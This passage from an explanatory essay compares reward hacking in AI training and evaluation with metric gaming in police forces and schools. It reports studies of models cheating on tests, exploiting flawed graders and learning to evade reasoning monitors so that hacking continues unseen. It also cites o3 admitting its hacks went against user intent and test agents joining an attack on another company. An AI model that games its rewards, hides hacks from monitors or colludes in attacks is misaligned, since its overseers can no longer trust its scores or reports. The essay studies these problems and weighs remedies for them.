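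Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of honest work and hacking for each problem. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's typical halfway point to within about 11%, more accurately than five real runs did. A sudden change is less alarming when a simple model can predict it, but the researchers fitted and tested the simulator on the same pool of problems, with a loophole they already knew about.

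Hacking does not always grow steadily before it takes over. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems with a flawed check. For about ten steps the models tried to hack and mostly failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they went back to solving the problems honestly, so someone evaluating them at step 20 would have concluded that the hacking had stopped. Then they began to hack in a different way that worked, and hacking dominated the rest of training. Five repetitions with each model gave the same pattern.

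*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more gradual start to exploitation. The researchers planted a bias in a written marking guide, trained against it, and compared the biased score with a clean one. Because exploitation had no sharp beginning, they gave a range of steps for its start as well as a single reference step. The start also varied a great deal between kinds of bias. A model can exploit a marker's slight preference for a certain style a little at a time, which makes this case closer to Gao and colleagues' reward models than to a test that a program passes or fails.

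Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in its production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as part of the evidence that reinforcement learning can discover an initially rare hack and rapidly amplify it. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a second model can check it for signs of cheating. METR cites OpenAI's 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models, by Baker and colleagues, as evidence that strong pressure to avoid detection by such a monitor can teach a model to evade it instead of to stop hacking. The hacking would then seem to stop while it continued undetected.

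### Cheating on tests

Training records show how hacking starts in one model. Test results from released models show how much cheating varies between models, but they are less useful for studying timing because each result covers only one point in time.

In 2025, METR tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program there, although those tasks may also have been harder. METR's figures are probably too low, since its two detection methods found five hacks between them in an earlier model's runs but agreed on only two.

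After one such hack, o3 was asked ten times whether its plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. METR also pays people to do its tasks, and pays them more for better scores, but it knows of only one who hacked the way the models do. Some people started their clocks late, as English ambulance trusts had done, and METR concedes that people might behave more like the models if it took away such easy tricks.

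A year later, the cheating was bad enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR treats attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
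|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

One model can have three such different results depending on how its cheating is counted. Suppose that it attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in two attempts, failing honestly in three and cheating in five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheats count as failures, 40% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so this task falls within the model's horizon only if the cheats count as successes.

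METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other test results that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also said it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the upper figure at nearly seven working weeks, although the longest tasks in the set take a person about a day. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

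Comparisons between AI models don't show that more capable models cheat more, although Pan and colleagues' simulations suggest they would. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some cyber-security tests, with no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Google's Gemini and 78% for xAI's Grok. On a different set of tests, by the security company Gray Swan, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

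Claude Opus 5.5 scores 11% on one test and 4.1% on the other, so the measured rate depends on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, so ability alone clearly doesn't determine how often a model cheats, and the way a developer trains its models probably matters more. The low rates could also understate the cheating. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant hacking disappeared, testers should look harder, because a model may have learned to hide it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, reports that, according to several sources, hacks are growing longer and more complex.

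None of these tests shows when hacking began across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers only four weeks. To track hacking over time, researchers would need to test every model since about 2023 on the same tasks, with the same prompts and definition of cheating.

### How AI systems differ from institutions

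In the fixed-cost model, total gaming in a police force rises smoothly because its thousands of members have different scruples and start gaming at different levels of reward. A trained AI model is a single policy, and every copy of it behaves according to the same probabilities. Without individual differences to smooth the curve, gaming should be more likely to start suddenly.

The training runs partly fit this pattern. Deng and colleagues found that when training reinforced a hack on one problem, hacking could become more likely on others, much as a practice spreads through an office by copying, except that no colleagues have to be persuaded. The match isn't exact, because a policy hacks with some probability, which can stay at 5% for some time. A model's behaviour also varies between tasks, as o3's did, so an average over many tasks may rise gradually even though hacking on each one starts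 abruptly. Agents may also influence one another while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages and many of them joined an attack on another company. METR linked the attack mainly to interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Across the industry there are also many developers, whose models differ about as much as Chicago's classrooms did.

Training also searches for loopholes far faster than people can. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged about 59,000 attempts each, and Prime Intellect says that anyone can reproduce its hack in under half an hour for less than a dollar. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 1.6% with 16 attempts at a problem and 6.2% with 64. Faster search should make hacking start earlier. It should also make the change look sudden in calendar time, because a few hundred training steps may take only an afternoon.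 The earlier halfway points that came with more attempts per problem fit this well.

The speed also helps auditors, because every attempt leaves a record. A hack that stayed at 0.01% of attempts would occur about six times in 59,000, and each instance would be recorded, unlike a crime that an officer never writes down. No human team could read every attempt, so developers have to use other models to look for hacks, and these miss some and raise many false alarms.

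A model has no job to lose and does not need to spend time working out a method. Without these fixed deterrents, gaming should grow in proportion to the reward, starting from the smallest rewards, which favours a gradual onset. The small amounts of cheating in every model that AISI tested and the spread of "Tuesday" from almost nothing are consistent with this. The best test would be to raise the reward for a hack in small steps and see whether hacking rises in proportion, but neither Prime Intellect nor Deng and colleagues varied the reward.

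Developers can create something like deterrence by lowering the score whenever a monitor catches a hack. The lowest rates on the Gray Swan test show that frequent cheating is not inevitable. But a penalty affects only the hacks that the monitor catches. New York officers may have responded to audits by refusing complaints, which left no report to check, and OpenAI's experience with monitors suggests that models can similarly shift to hacks that monitors miss. Hidden hacking could then grow as gradually as before and still surprise whoever eventually finds it.

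Finally, a developer can change a score quickly. New York needed a citywide reform to stop teachers marking up near misses, whereas an engineer can repair a faulty test in a day and train the model again. Quick repairs should shorten each episode of gaming, but they should also make gaming stop and start abruptly, as each repair removes one loophole and the model finds another. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them, which suggests that models sometimes find loopholes faster than developers can repair them. As with Washington's lapsed audits, errors can be corrected only if someone notices them.

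A repair can also make things worse. In one of its runs, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter v, which ruled out "silver". The hack became common anyway, because the new rule made the official task so hard that the secret reward was the only one the model could still improve. METR recommends using a monitor to find the faults in a score and then fixing them, instead of penalising the model for exploiting them. Deng and colleagues left the score unchanged and used their simulator to choose better orders for presenting the same problems. On average, the models then trained for almost twice as long before half of their attempts were hacks.
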